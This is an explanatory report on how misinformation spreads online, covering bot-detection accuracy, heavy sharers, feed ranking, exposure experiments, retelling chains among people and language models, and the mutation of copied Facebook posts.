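For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to 120 low-credibility sites in 2016 and 2017. They looked for bots with Botometer, a program from their own laboratory that scores accounts from 0 to 1 for signs of automation. With a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 6% of sampled accounts as bots, and these sent 31% of the tweets. Likely bots were most common in the first seconds after an article appeared, and they tended to mention users with many followers. Humans retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other humans.

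These figures depend on Botometer's accuracy. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) ran it on accounts known to belong to humans. It flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018 and 12% of Nobel laureates in May 2019. The researchers also inspected hundreds of accounts that Botometer-based studies would count as bots and found no malicious bots.

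For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a tool catches 80 of them but also flags 10% of the 9,900 humans. It flags 80 + 990 = 1,070 accounts, so a researcher who trusts it will report that 10.7% of accounts are bots when only 1% are. Raising the threshold would lower the estimate, but the researcher would already need to know how common bots are to choose the right threshold.

Shao and colleagues labelled 6% of accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer mislabelled more than 6% of the accounts in several groups of known humans, so many of the accounts Shao and colleagues labelled may have belonged to very active people. Shao and colleagues tested whether Botometer simply gives active accounts higher scores and concluded that it does not, and Gallwitz and Kreil did not inspect the accounts in that study. Even if most of the labels are wrong, the 31% figure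 still shows that a small group of accounts did much of the posting, but it would not show that they were automated.

Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of their supersharers were "cyborgs", people who automate part of their posting. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked this in the larger panel by combining Botometer with manual labels, and estimated that at most 7.1% of supersharers were bots. Posting times and the apps used gave no sign of automation either. Three-quarters of the supersharers' tweets were retweets, which suggests that they were retweeting by hand. More sophisticated automation could have escaped these checks, and a panel of real voters cannot be used to estimate how many bots there are on a platform. The data come from 2016 to 2020, before language models made convincing automated accounts cheap to run.

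### Influencers and coordinated campaigns

Some accounts matter because many people reshare their posts, regardless of how often they post. Shao and colleagues removed accounts from their retweet network one by one and found that removing the most influential ones reduced retweets the most. Those accounts were unlikely to be bots.

The best-known estimate of influencers' role comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which attributed 65% of COVID-19 misinformation to twelve people. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (Kramer, Greve and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that the spreading is extremely concentrated. This share depends on which posts are counted, and a collection built around well-known anti-vaccine accounts would give those accounts a large share.

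To find such accounts from public data, Kramer and colleagues tested 27 scores on 261,371 retweets from the early months of the pandemic. They recommend a version of the H-index, which academics use to rank researchers. An account has an H-index of 10 if 10 of its conspiracy tweets each got at least 10 retweets. An account with only one viral tweet scores 1, so the index picks out accounts that repeatedly post widely shared conspiracy tweets.

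To judge each score, they deleted the top-ranked accounts from the data and counted the retweets that disappeared. This assumes that people who retweeted a deleted account would not have found the same story elsewhere. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, give a reason to doubt this assumption. Among 30.7 million tweets with news links, the top spreaders of centre and left-leaning news, mostly journalists, drove the activity of ordinary users. For fake news, the activity of Trump supporters drove that of the top spreaders. If heavy sharers mainly serve an existing demand, others may replace them if they were removed. However, the method infers influence from the order in which activity rises and falls, so an outside event that reached ordinary supporters first could produce the same pattern.

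The contribution of coordinated campaigns is the least well measured. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed an account run by Russia's influence campaign in 2016, compared with the 5.2% of voters who followed a supersharer in 2020. Following an account does not mean seeing its posts, let alone believing them. The estimate is also probably too low, because researchers can count only exposed accounts, and state-backed operations rotate their accounts to avoid exposure.

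### Ranking algorithms

Platforms decide which posts appear at the top of a feed, usually by predicting how each user will react. X published much of its ranking code in 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain that the code multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.

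Suppose that X predicts these reactions to the Easterby chlorine rumour and to the water plant's denial:

| | Reply | Retweet | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.285 | 0.200 |
| Denial | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.305 | 0.135 |

If the other weights stay the same, the denial ranks first with the old reply weight and the rumour ranks first with the new one. With either weight, likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao argue that this favours misinformation, which gets more of its engagement from quick reactions. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 46% for tweets linking to high-credibility sites.

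They then rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated it on tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing its weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a tweet back until it was likely to draw enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage without lowering total engagement. The rule assumes that replies are thoughtful, but McLoughlin and colleagues found more outrage in replies to low-quality links, so on a real platform it might reward posts that start arguments.

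Audits of X's live feed measure what content people see, but mostly not whether it is true. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's algorithmic "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content, which is not necessarily false.

On Facebook and Instagram, users' own choices may affect exposure to untrustworthy sources more than ranking does. AdNews reports that most of this exposure came from accounts users chose to follow, not from recommendations or reshares. But an experiment on X shows that ranking can also affect whom people follow.

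### What happens when exposure changes

The July 2026 study also included an experiment, run from 24 September to 23 December 2020, that removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of about half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. UTS reports that exposure to these posts in the targeted feeds fell by about 70%. Total daily views of the posts fell by only a little over half, probably because people also saw them in parts of the apps that the experiment did not change. Facebook users saw 2.6 a day instead of 5.6, and Instagram users 10.6 instead of 22.9.

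For each platform, the researchers compared the two groups on ten outcomes, such as polarisation, trust in the media, and whether people believed false claims or could distinguish them from true ones. None of the ten changed measurably, even among the people who had seen the most untrustworthy content.

The result for the heaviest consumers is less informative than the overall one. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with n people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. With 8,000 people in each group, that is about 0.04, a very small effect. If the heaviest consumers were 2.5% of the participants, or 200 in each group, the detectable difference would be 0.28, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on them. Splitting the participants between two platforms would reduce the sensitivity further.

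There are other reasons to read the result narrowly. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Meta also introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to slow falsehoods for everyone, so the comparison group was not using an ordinary Facebook. The study could count only sources that fact-checkers had already identified.

Removing content may also be a poor way to measure the effect it had when people first saw it. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran two simultaneous experiments on X with nearly 5,000 Americans. Some switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, and others did the reverse. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), switching the algorithm on made users' opinions more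 conservative on policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

That experiment measured political attitudes, not false beliefs, but it shows that an effect can persist after its cause is gone. A three-month removal experiment would miss such an effect.

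Adding reliable content may do more than removing unreliable content. UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* describes a 2024 experiment with 3,395 WhatsApp and Instagram users in France and Germany. Encouraging people to follow news organisations made their beliefs more accurate.

Panel studies follow the same people over time without changing what they see. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) reports two that R. Kelly Garrett's team at Ohio State University ran. One surveyed participants in five waves during the 2020 US campaign, and the other surveyed them about COVID-19 in seven monthly waves from December 2020. Before each wave, the researchers picked true and false stories that were getting high engagement on social media, then asked participants which were true. Software on participants'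 devices recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

Participants scored about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Tracked use of the platforms had no significant relation to this score, and self-reported use of YouTube and Twitter was associated, if at all, with slightly better scores. But time on Facebook is a crude measure of exposure to falsehoods, because one person may spend an hour a day there looking at family photographs while another spends it in anti-vaccine groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their results may not hold for the few people who see most of the false content.

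In two experiments, people stopped using Facebook. In the 2018 experiment, people who left for a month knew less about politics. In the 2020 experiment, people who left knew less about the news but were slightly less likely to believe three false claims.

### Where harm could still occur

UTS estimates that unflagged misleading vaccine content, some of it factually accurate, had 46 times as much total impact on people's intention to get vaccinated as the content fact-checkers flagged. The estimate combines experiments on how a single post changes that intention with data on how many people saw each post. A tiny effect per view becomes large across tens of millions of views. It is less certain whether the change in intention lasts or stops anyone from getting vaccinated.

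Some users see far more content from untrustworthy sources than the average suggests. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, these sources supplied at least 14% of everything they saw, and about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The experiments have little power to detect effects among such users, so a lack of measurable change is not good evidence that the content is harmless to them.

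The evidence also has a gap around crises. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, users tended to support rumours until someone resolved them, which can take hours or days. If Easterby's residents rush to buy bottled water on Tuesday and learn the truth on Thursday, a survey in November will find no false beliefs, even though the shops ran out of water. There is much less evidence about what people do in those hours than about what they post.

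| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sources from feeds for three months (UTS) | Small average changes in beliefs and attitudes | Earlier lasting effects, short-lived beliefs, effects on small groups |
| Switching a feed's algorithm for seven weeks (Gauthier and colleagues) | Changes in attitudes and in accounts followed | Effects of particular false claims |
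| Surveys every two weeks or month, with tracking (Li and colleagues) | A broad link between time online and accuracy | Cause and effect, and exposure to particular claims |
| Showing people single posts in an experiment | Immediate changes in intention | Whether the change lasts or affects behaviour |

None of these designs can detect a change in what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment on a few thousand users does not change the supply of posts for either group.

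### What a detection system can achieve

Even if a system detected misinformation perfectly and a platform halved people's exposure to it, average beliefs would probably not change within a few months. Developers should not promise such a change, and a trial that measures only average beliefs will probably make even a good system look useless. More realistic aims are to reduce how much misinformation the most exposed groups see, shorten the time before a dangerous rumour is answered, and find harmful claims that no one has flagged.

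Part of the work is easy because a few accounts do most of the spreading. If the pattern in the 2020 panel holds across Twitter, a list of well under 1% of accounts would cover most of the links to known fake news sites, though that could still mean tens of thousands of accounts. But such lists miss new accounts and false claims from otherwise reliable sources. Meta's list also depended on fact-checkers' strikes, and the company ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025. Some measures, such as limits on posting, need no detector. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, limiting each account to 20 political links a day cut content from fake news sources by 32% and affected only 1% of the content from people who were not supersharers.

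Concentration also affects how many of a detector's alerts are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the posts from untrustworthy sources and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 posts from a feed like the median Facebook user's, 110 come from such sources. The detector flags 99 of them along with about 495 others, so only about one alert in six is correct. In a feed where 14% of posts come from such sources, it flags 1,260 of them and 430 others, so about three alerts in four are correct. A detector that raises mostly false alarms on a general feed could therefore be useful on the pages and groups where the most exposed people spend their time.

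## How a story changes when people or language models retell it

A detector that monitors the right pages and groups will still miss a false story if it does not recognise a reworded version. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how stories change in retelling, mostly with the transmission chain, a controlled version of the children's game of telephone. More recently, researchers have also run these chains with language models.

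### The transmission chain

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a short text and lists the pieces of information in it.
2. One person reads the text and then retells it from memory.
3. Another person reads only that retelling and retells it in turn. The chain continues in this way, often for three people.
4. The researcher counts how many of the listed pieces survive in each version.

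Each person in a retelling chain sees only the previous version, so nobody can check the original to correct a mistake. Researchers start many chains from the same text to distinguish common tendencies from one person's mistakes.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett passed folk tales and descriptions of sporting events along chains of people for his book *Remembering* (1932), which made the method well known. Retellers dropped many details. When part of a story made no sense to them, they tended to invent a cause to explain it, as Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*.

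Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied how rumours change in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One participant looked at a picture and described it to someone who had not seen it, who described it to the next person, and so on. They found three patterns. In levelling, the story loses detail and becomes shorter and easier to tell. In sharpening, the few details that remain become more prominent. In assimilation, people reshape the story to fit what they already believe or care about.

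An invented chain about the Easterby water plant shows all three.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "On Tuesday an engineer at the Easterby plant switched off one of its two chlorine pumps for an hour to replace a seal. Mrs Hale from Mill Road rang the council about the smell, and a clerk told her the water was safe." |
| First retelling | "An engineer switched off a chlorine pump at the Easterby plant on Tuesday. A woman rang the council about the smell, and they said the water was safe." |
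| Second retelling | "They switched off the chlorine at the water plant. A woman rang to complain about the smell and the council told her it was fine." |
| Third retelling | "The council switched off our chlorine to save money, and when a woman complained about the stink they told her to stop fussing." |

Levelling removed the other pump, the hour, the seal and Mrs Hale's name. Sharpening made the phone call take up more than half of the final version and turned the smell into a stink. Assimilation added a motive, because the last reteller expects the council to cut corners. The story became false before that, when "a chlorine pump" turned into "the chlorine", a change that did not require anyone to lie.

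Allport and Postman found that about 70% of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings, according to a psychology wiki on Fandom. In their best-known example of assimilation, a picture showed a white man holding a razor, but after several retellings people remembered him as Black, according to *Spreading Rumors*, a Macmillan textbook figure. Researchers have since found simplification and assimilation in real conspiracy posts.

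### Duplicating, translating and reducing

How much a message changes depends on what the reteller is trying to do. In a 1958 paper on the errors people make when passing on messages, the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished between duplicating, translating and reducing a message.

Someone who copies the Easterby story tries to reproduce every word, so any changes are accidental, such as typing errors. Someone who translates it into Polish or plainer English tries to keep the content while replacing the words. A headline writer has to leave things out, and even a careful one may omit the other pump.

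Duplicates, translations and reduced versions of a story each create a different problem for a detector. A simple text search finds duplicates, and embeddings can often find translations. A reduced version may make a different claim from the original, and then a fact-check of the original no longer applies.

People often shorten a message as they retell it, so it is hard to tell whether a distortion comes from the shortening or from the repeated retelling. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) separated the two effects using the abstracts of 16 medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long. One paid worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and the chain continued with summaries of 250, 125 and 64 characters. For comparison, other workers cut the original abstract directly to each length. Any difference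 between summaries of the same length therefore comes from the chain.

The chains did the most damage to the most important information. At a given length, the chains' summaries stated a study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did, while minor facts about the participants survived comparatively well. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but a lower risk after the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain, the 64-character version contradicted this finding.

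When a worker started from the best summary at the previous length, the new summary kept most kinds of fact at least as well as one written directly from the abstract. A clear 500-character text is probably easier to shorten than a technical abstract. Summaries that kept the original's key terms also lost less in later steps than equally good ones that paraphrased them. Social media posts are usually shorter and simpler than medical abstracts, so they may lose less when passed through several people.

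### Which details survive

Researchers who study chains of retelling have long expected negative, threatening and disgusting details to survive best, because they think people evolved to notice danger and disease. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested this with 1,080 British participants in 360 chains of three. Each of three stories tested one kind of detail, and half of the chains received a version with a neutral detail instead. In one story, about a hospital outbreak, the disease spread either through contaminated faeces in the toilets or through touch.

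Acerbi then showed the same texts to 1,200 other people and asked whether they would share each one, either anonymously on a large network or with friends.

| Detail | Retelling from memory | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Helped | Helped | Helped |
| Threatening | Helped | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Disgusting | No clear effect | Reduced sharing | No clear effect |

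When a story included the negative detail, the odds that people would share it were 1.9 times as high in the anonymous condition and 1.8 times as high among friends. Threatening details may help a story spread only when people retell it, because such details are easier to remember and sharing a story doesn't require remembering it. Acerbi suggests that content may matter less in online sharing than in retelling.

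The evidence for that is limited. Each kind of detail appeared in only one story, so a result could be due to that story rather than to disgust or threat in general. Participants also said only what they would share, and in the study of vaccine news in sub-Saharan Africa, far more people said they would share an article than actually shared it.

A retold story can keep its effect on its audience after its facts are lost. Breithaupt and colleagues wrote three stories about people in difficulty, such as a student who does not know the answers in an exam, and gave each one seven possible endings, from predictable to very surprising. Chains of three people retold the stories, and 500 others rated how surprising the retellings were.

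By the third retelling, the texts were 77% shorter and kept only 23.5% of the details, but they stayed about as surprising as the originals, whether those were mildly or very surprising. Surprise ratings of the originals and the final retellings correlated at 0.69, 0.86 and 0.93 for the three stories (1 is a perfect correlation).

In 30.7% of the final retellings, the event that had made the ending surprising was missing. Even in these, the level of surprise correlated with the original's in two of the three stories (0.46 and 0.43), but only weakly in the third (0.15). Breithaupt and colleagues conclude that retellers try to surprise their audience as much as the story surprised them, and will use different events to do it. If so, a false story could keep its appeal after losing the names and events a detector would use to recognise it.

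### How a rumour loses its source

Many false rumours are attributed to a friend of a friend, as in "a friend's father is a policeman, and he told her". Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, studied this pattern in experiments with 1,824 participants. In the first, people rated a rumour 4.11 out of 7 for plausibility when it came from a well-placed friend of a friend, and 3.43 when it came from "a friend". When they repeated the experiment, the gap was smaller (3.68 against 3.30) and could have been chance, but the combined results favoured the well-placed source.

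In the retelling experiments, people rarely added the extra link that an accurate retelling needs, such as changing "a friend's father" to "a friend of a friend's father". Those who mentioned a well-placed source usually put it two steps away, regardless of the distance in the version they had read. This makes the source seem close and believable however far the rumour has travelled. In Easterby, "my cousin works at the water plant" could circulate for weeks without anyone being able to find the cousin.

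Retellers also often dropped a rumour's source and seldom invented one. When Altay and colleagues gave people a rumour to retell, 36.5% left out the well-placed source if there was one, and only 3.1% made one up if there was none. If these rates held at every step of a long chain, about 80% of the rumours would end up with no source more specific than "a friend". Yet real rumours often cite a well-placed friend of a friend, which suggests that the chain design leaves something out.

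### What a laboratory chain leaves out

In a standard chain, each person hears the story once, from one other person. People outside the laboratory often hear a rumour several times. Altay and colleagues modelled this with their finding that someone who hears a rumour from a well-placed friend of a friend repeats that attribution with probability 0.45. If a fraction p of people use the attribution, and everyone hears the rumour from k of them at random, the fraction in the next round is

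1 − (1 − 0.45p)^k

When p is small, this is close to 0.45 × k × p. The attribution therefore spreads only if 0.45 × k is above 1, the same threshold that applies to a cascade's infectiousness R. It dies out with one or two sources per person, but with three, 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and it spreads until about 64% of people use it. So losses in a single chain overstate how much a whole population forgets.

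An experiment with real learners supports this. People passed information on better after learning it from two people than after learning it twice from the same person, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how culture changes.

Participants in most chains also have to retell whatever they receive, whereas people outside the laboratory choose what to read and pass on. They don't pass on most stories.

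The largest omission from laboratory chains is the share button. As Acerbi points out, sharing a post requires neither memory nor understanding, and it reproduces the text exactly. The wording changes only when someone types their own version or edits a copy. Suppose one in twenty people who pass on the Easterby post rewrites it. After ten steps, the chance that nobody has changed the wording is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, whereas all ten people in a laboratory chain would have rewritten it.

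On a platform, the original can circulate alongside its variants, and one edited version can reach thousands of people without further changes. Chain experiments are good evidence of the direction in which people change a story when they put it into their own words, but they cannot show how often people do so or which versions other users prefer to share.

### Language models as retellers

People now use language models to summarise and rewrite text, and can ask them for many versions of a claim. Researchers use chains of models, in which each model rewrites the previous one's output, to test whether a text changes in the same ways as when people retell it.

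Language models show some of the same biases as people when they retell stories. People passing a story along a chain favour, among other things, negative over positive information, social over non-social information, and details that fit a stereotype over details that do not. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave models the kind of material that earlier researchers had given people, and Derex and colleagues report that many of the human tendencies reappeared. This is unsurprising, because models learn from text that people wrote. But *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) notes that another experiment, by Chuang and colleagues, found that models strongly favour factual information, a tendency that people do not share.

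Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts written by people. A model received a text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it, and its output became the next input. The researchers measured the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of each version, then fitted a line for each measure:

final value = I + s × starting value

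Texts that start far apart stay far apart if s is close to 1, but if s is close to 0 they all end up in nearly the same place, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Suppose that for toxicity I = 0.1 and s = 0.2. A text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.28, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.12, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16.

Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, and attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts after many steps often differed markedly from texts after a single step. Testing a model on one rewrite can therefore miss a small bias that grows with repetition.

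Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tracked individual facts as a language model repeatedly retold a news article. They wrote a 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and listed 26 details in it, such as names, dates, survey figures, quotations and expressions of doubt. Gemini 3.0 Flash received the article and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 such steps each.

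On average 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted, while figures, quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. Asking the model to write the last version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details. The instruction to pick out the important parts partly explains the loss, since following it reduces the text, in Campbell's sense, at every step.

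Across this and four similar studies, readers found the final versions more credible and better written than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. The loss of attributions matters most to a fact-checker, who needs to know who first made a claim and on what evidence. Retelling removes that information but keeps the claim, as in Altay and colleagues' experiments with people.

Models and people seem to treat emotion differently. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that model chains weakened emotional language, especially negative moral emotion, and moved both confident and cautious texts towards moderate confidence. In Breithaupt and colleagues' study, people kept the surprise in a story largely intact. A neutral summary by a model might therefore remove some of the outrage that makes people want to share a false story. But these models were following neutral instructions, and someone running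 a campaign could ask for an angrier version.

### Simulated networks of retellers

A chain of retellings doesn't include an audience or differences between retellers. *Beyond Static Artifacts* (Teng, Si and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a network of 90 users, each a language model assigned traits such as age, job, ideology and personality. The users started with claims that GPT-4o had written from news summaries and rewrote them as they passed them on, for up to 30 steps.

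In some runs, the users rewrote the claims freely. For about three-quarters of the finished claims, three other models checked and redirected each version until it reached a target the researchers had set, such as an emotional style or an opposing stance. Teng and colleagues then tested whether systems could tell the claims from texts that make no checkable claim, such as personal experiences.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Midway | After the last rewrite |
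|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa, a smaller classifier | 88.5% | 86.7% | 84.8% |

The rewritten claims were harder to detect, though detection here meant spotting a claim, not judging whether it is true. Teng and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to dilution, since the claims grew much faster in length than in information. The researchers had steered most of the claims towards a chosen style or stance, so the drop in detection also reflects those choices.

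A separate test of truth used 240 true claims that users rewrote freely. Many drifted towards half-true or false with more steps. GPT-4o then graded the results on a six-grade scale from "true" to "pants on fire". In a randomly connected network, it was right 25.0% of the time after ten steps and 15.8% after 30, the latter being about what guessing would give.

This overstates the problem for a fact-checker. GPT-5.1 assigned the grades treated as correct, and its agreement with human graders was only 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some claims also turned into different claims. One began as the statement that scientists discovered mRNA in the 1960s and, after 30 rewrites, had become a rumour that old mRNA research might get the city's poor better injections. No single fact-check would settle both, so the rewrites had replaced the original claim rather than made it less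 true.

Adding the rewritten claims to a classifier's training set still improved its accuracy, from 72.5% to 77.5% on a test in which the researchers had changed how detailed the claims were. On tests in which they had changed the style or stance, the gain was about two percentage points.

### How far the simulations match people

Teng and colleagues compared their simulated users with people who rewrote claims on two topics for ten steps. They scored each version from 1 to 10 on how far it had moved from the original, averaging changes in wording, certainty, sentiment and other features.

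| Topic | People after 10 steps | Simulated users after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Regional news | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| COVID-19 | 5.08 | 5.33 |

The scores are close, and most of the change came early in both groups, though the simulated users drifted slightly further at every measured step. But the scores measure how much a story changed and give little information about how it changed. A version that dropped a detail can be as far from the original as one that added an accusation. The comparison also stops at step 10, while the simulations run to step 30.

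The length of the rewritten claims is a reason to doubt that the simulation matches how people retell stories. When the simulated users rewrote claims freely, the average claim grew from about 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 27, whereas stories reliably shrink in human chains. Part of the difference may be that a one-sentence claim leaves less to cut than a story of 13 to 16 sentences. Still, a detector trained on these claims may learn to expect long, elaborate variants when people mostly write short ones.

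Teng and colleagues also note that their results agree with earlier research. For example, their simulated conservative users distorted claims most, and studies of real users have found that conservatives share more unreliable news. This is weak support, because a model told to play a "Traditional Conservative" may be drawing on descriptions of conservatives in its training text. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users also have fixed traits, don't remember past events and don't change their minds.

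There is much less evidence about real campaigns. In all of these experiments the researchers chose the starting text and wrote the instructions, so the results do not show how many of the variants on X or WhatsApp came from a language model, or whether those variants spread further than the ones people write. Reading the posts may not be enough to identify the ones a model wrote. When Teng and colleagues asked human experts to tell simulated claims from real ones, the experts were 81.5% accurate for claims rewritten five times but 55.0% accurate for claims rewritten 20 times, where guessing would give 50%. A reliable count would probably need both AI companies' records of what users asked their models to write and platforms' records of what those users posted.

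## How edited copies compete on social media

The best data on how often people edit a text on a real platform, and which versions others then pass on, come from the years before Facebook status updates had a "Share" button. To pass on a friend's text, people had to copy and paste it into their own update, and could change it before posting.

In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied 4,087 such texts, which people posted more than 460 million times between April 2009 and October 2011. They call each text a meme, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that spread and evolve much as genes do. Most were jokes, games, chain letters and statements of opinion, so they are better evidence about copying in general than about false claims.

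### Tracing each copy to its parent

Two of the four researchers worked at Facebook, and they could see who had posted what and who was friends with whom. They reconstructed the copying in four steps:

1. They collected status updates that contained instructions such as "copy", "paste" or "repost".
2. They grouped updates that shared enough four-word sequences into one meme, and kept memes with at least one variant that people had posted 100 times.
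3. For each post, they looked for friends of the user who had posted the meme earlier. They took the most similar of those posts as the parent, and the most recent one if there was a tie.
4. If the text matched a friend's earlier post exactly, they counted it as a copy. If it was new, they counted it as a mutation.

The mutation rate, μ, is the proportion of copies that introduce a new edit. This estimate is conservative because a user may have copied a post less similar than the assumed source and changed more of it.

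One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to keep it as their status for the rest of the day. People posted the most common wording more than 470,000 times. Another 60,000 posts put "thinks that" in front, so that the text followed the user's name. Some users changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and later copies kept the change. The mutation rate was 0.11, about twice the one in twenty assumed earlier for the Easterby post. At a rate of 0.11, the chance that ten copies in a row are exact is 0.89¹⁰, or 31%.

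Edits were most common at the beginning and end of a text, probably because people missed a few words when they selected it or typed their own before or after it. On average, a four-word sequence from the middle of a meme's most popular variant appeared in 70% of the other variants, compared with 59% for the first four words and 50% for the last four. A detector that compares opening words would therefore miss copies that one comparing middle words would catch.

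Adamic and colleagues measured the size of an edit by its edit distance, the number of characters you must add or delete to turn one text into the other. Changing "thinks that" to "agrees that" gives a distance of 10, while changing "the water is safe" to "the water is unsafe" gives a distance of 2. Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks*, object that edit distance ignores meaning and that most people no longer pass on posts by copying and pasting. Both objections are fair, and mutation rates are probably lower on a platform with a share button.

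### Popularity without any advantage

A few variants of each meme accounted for a large share of its posts, while most variants were rare. It is tempting to conclude that the popular variants were better written, but a simple model produces the same inequality when all variants are equally good. The statistician Udny Yule devised it in the 1920s to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species. Applied to memes, the Yule process has three rules:

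- The process starts with one post.
- Every existing post is equally likely to be the next one that somebody copies.
- With probability μ the copy contains a mutation and starts a new variant. Otherwise it adds one post to its parent's variant.

A variant with 1,000 posts is 1,000 times as likely to gain the next copy as a variant with one post, so variants that get ahead early tend to stay ahead. After a long time, the probability that a variant has exactly y posts is

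P(Y = y) = ρB(y, ρ + 1), where ρ = 1/(1 − μ)

B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), and Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers. Newman (2005) derives an equivalent formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The formula Adamic and colleagues print seems to contain a slip, because it goes to zero as μ approaches 0. The limit they state, 1/(y(y + 1)), is correct and follows from the standard form.

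The simplest case, y = 1, shows where the formula comes from. Let p be the share of variants with a single post. Each new variant adds one to that group. Between one new variant and the next there are on average (1 − μ)/μ exact copies. Since there are 1/μ posts per variant, each of these copies has probability μp of landing on a single-post variant and removing it from the group. The group therefore loses (1 − μ)p variants for each new one, and its share stays constant only if

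p = 1 − (1 − μ)p, which gives p = 1/(2 − μ)

For the "no one should" meme, μ = 0.11 and p = 0.53, so the model predicts that about half of the variants appear only once, although the average variant has about nine posts (1/0.11). The most popular 1% of variants would contain roughly 60% of all posts. An analyst who searched for exactly those wordings would find most of the copies but would need a more flexible method to find the rest.

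For large y, the formula becomes a power law with exponent 1 + ρ, which is close to 2 when mutations are rare. Adamic and colleagues found a power law in 121 of the 123 memes with over 100,000 variants, with an average exponent of 2.01.

They also compared the model with data using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all variants are equally popular and approaches 1 if one variant has nearly all the posts. For low mutation rates the Yule process predicts

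G = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ)

which for μ = 0.11 is 0.89/1.11, or about 0.80. Across 876 memes that spread almost entirely between friends, the mutation rate and the Gini coefficient had a correlation of −0.97.

That correlation is less decisive than it looks, because the Gini coefficient would fall steadily as the mutation rate rises even if nobody ever copied a mutated version. In that case it would equal 1 − μ. The power laws are better evidence, but as Adamic and colleagues note, many processes produce them. The data are consistent with most edits being neutral, meaning they do not affect how often people copy a text, but they do not rule out that some edits help.

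The model fits poorly for a few memes that asked people to change them, for example by adding their place of birth. Many users independently typed the same large city, which made some variants much more popular than the model predicts. Identical wording therefore does not prove that one post was copied from another.

### Edits that raise copying

Selection among variants means that people copy some variants more often because of their content. To look for selection, Adamic and colleagues took each four-word phrase and compared variants that contained it with variants of the same meme that did not.

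| Phrase | Average popularity relative to variants without it | Memes compared |
|---|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 | 25 |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 | 25 |
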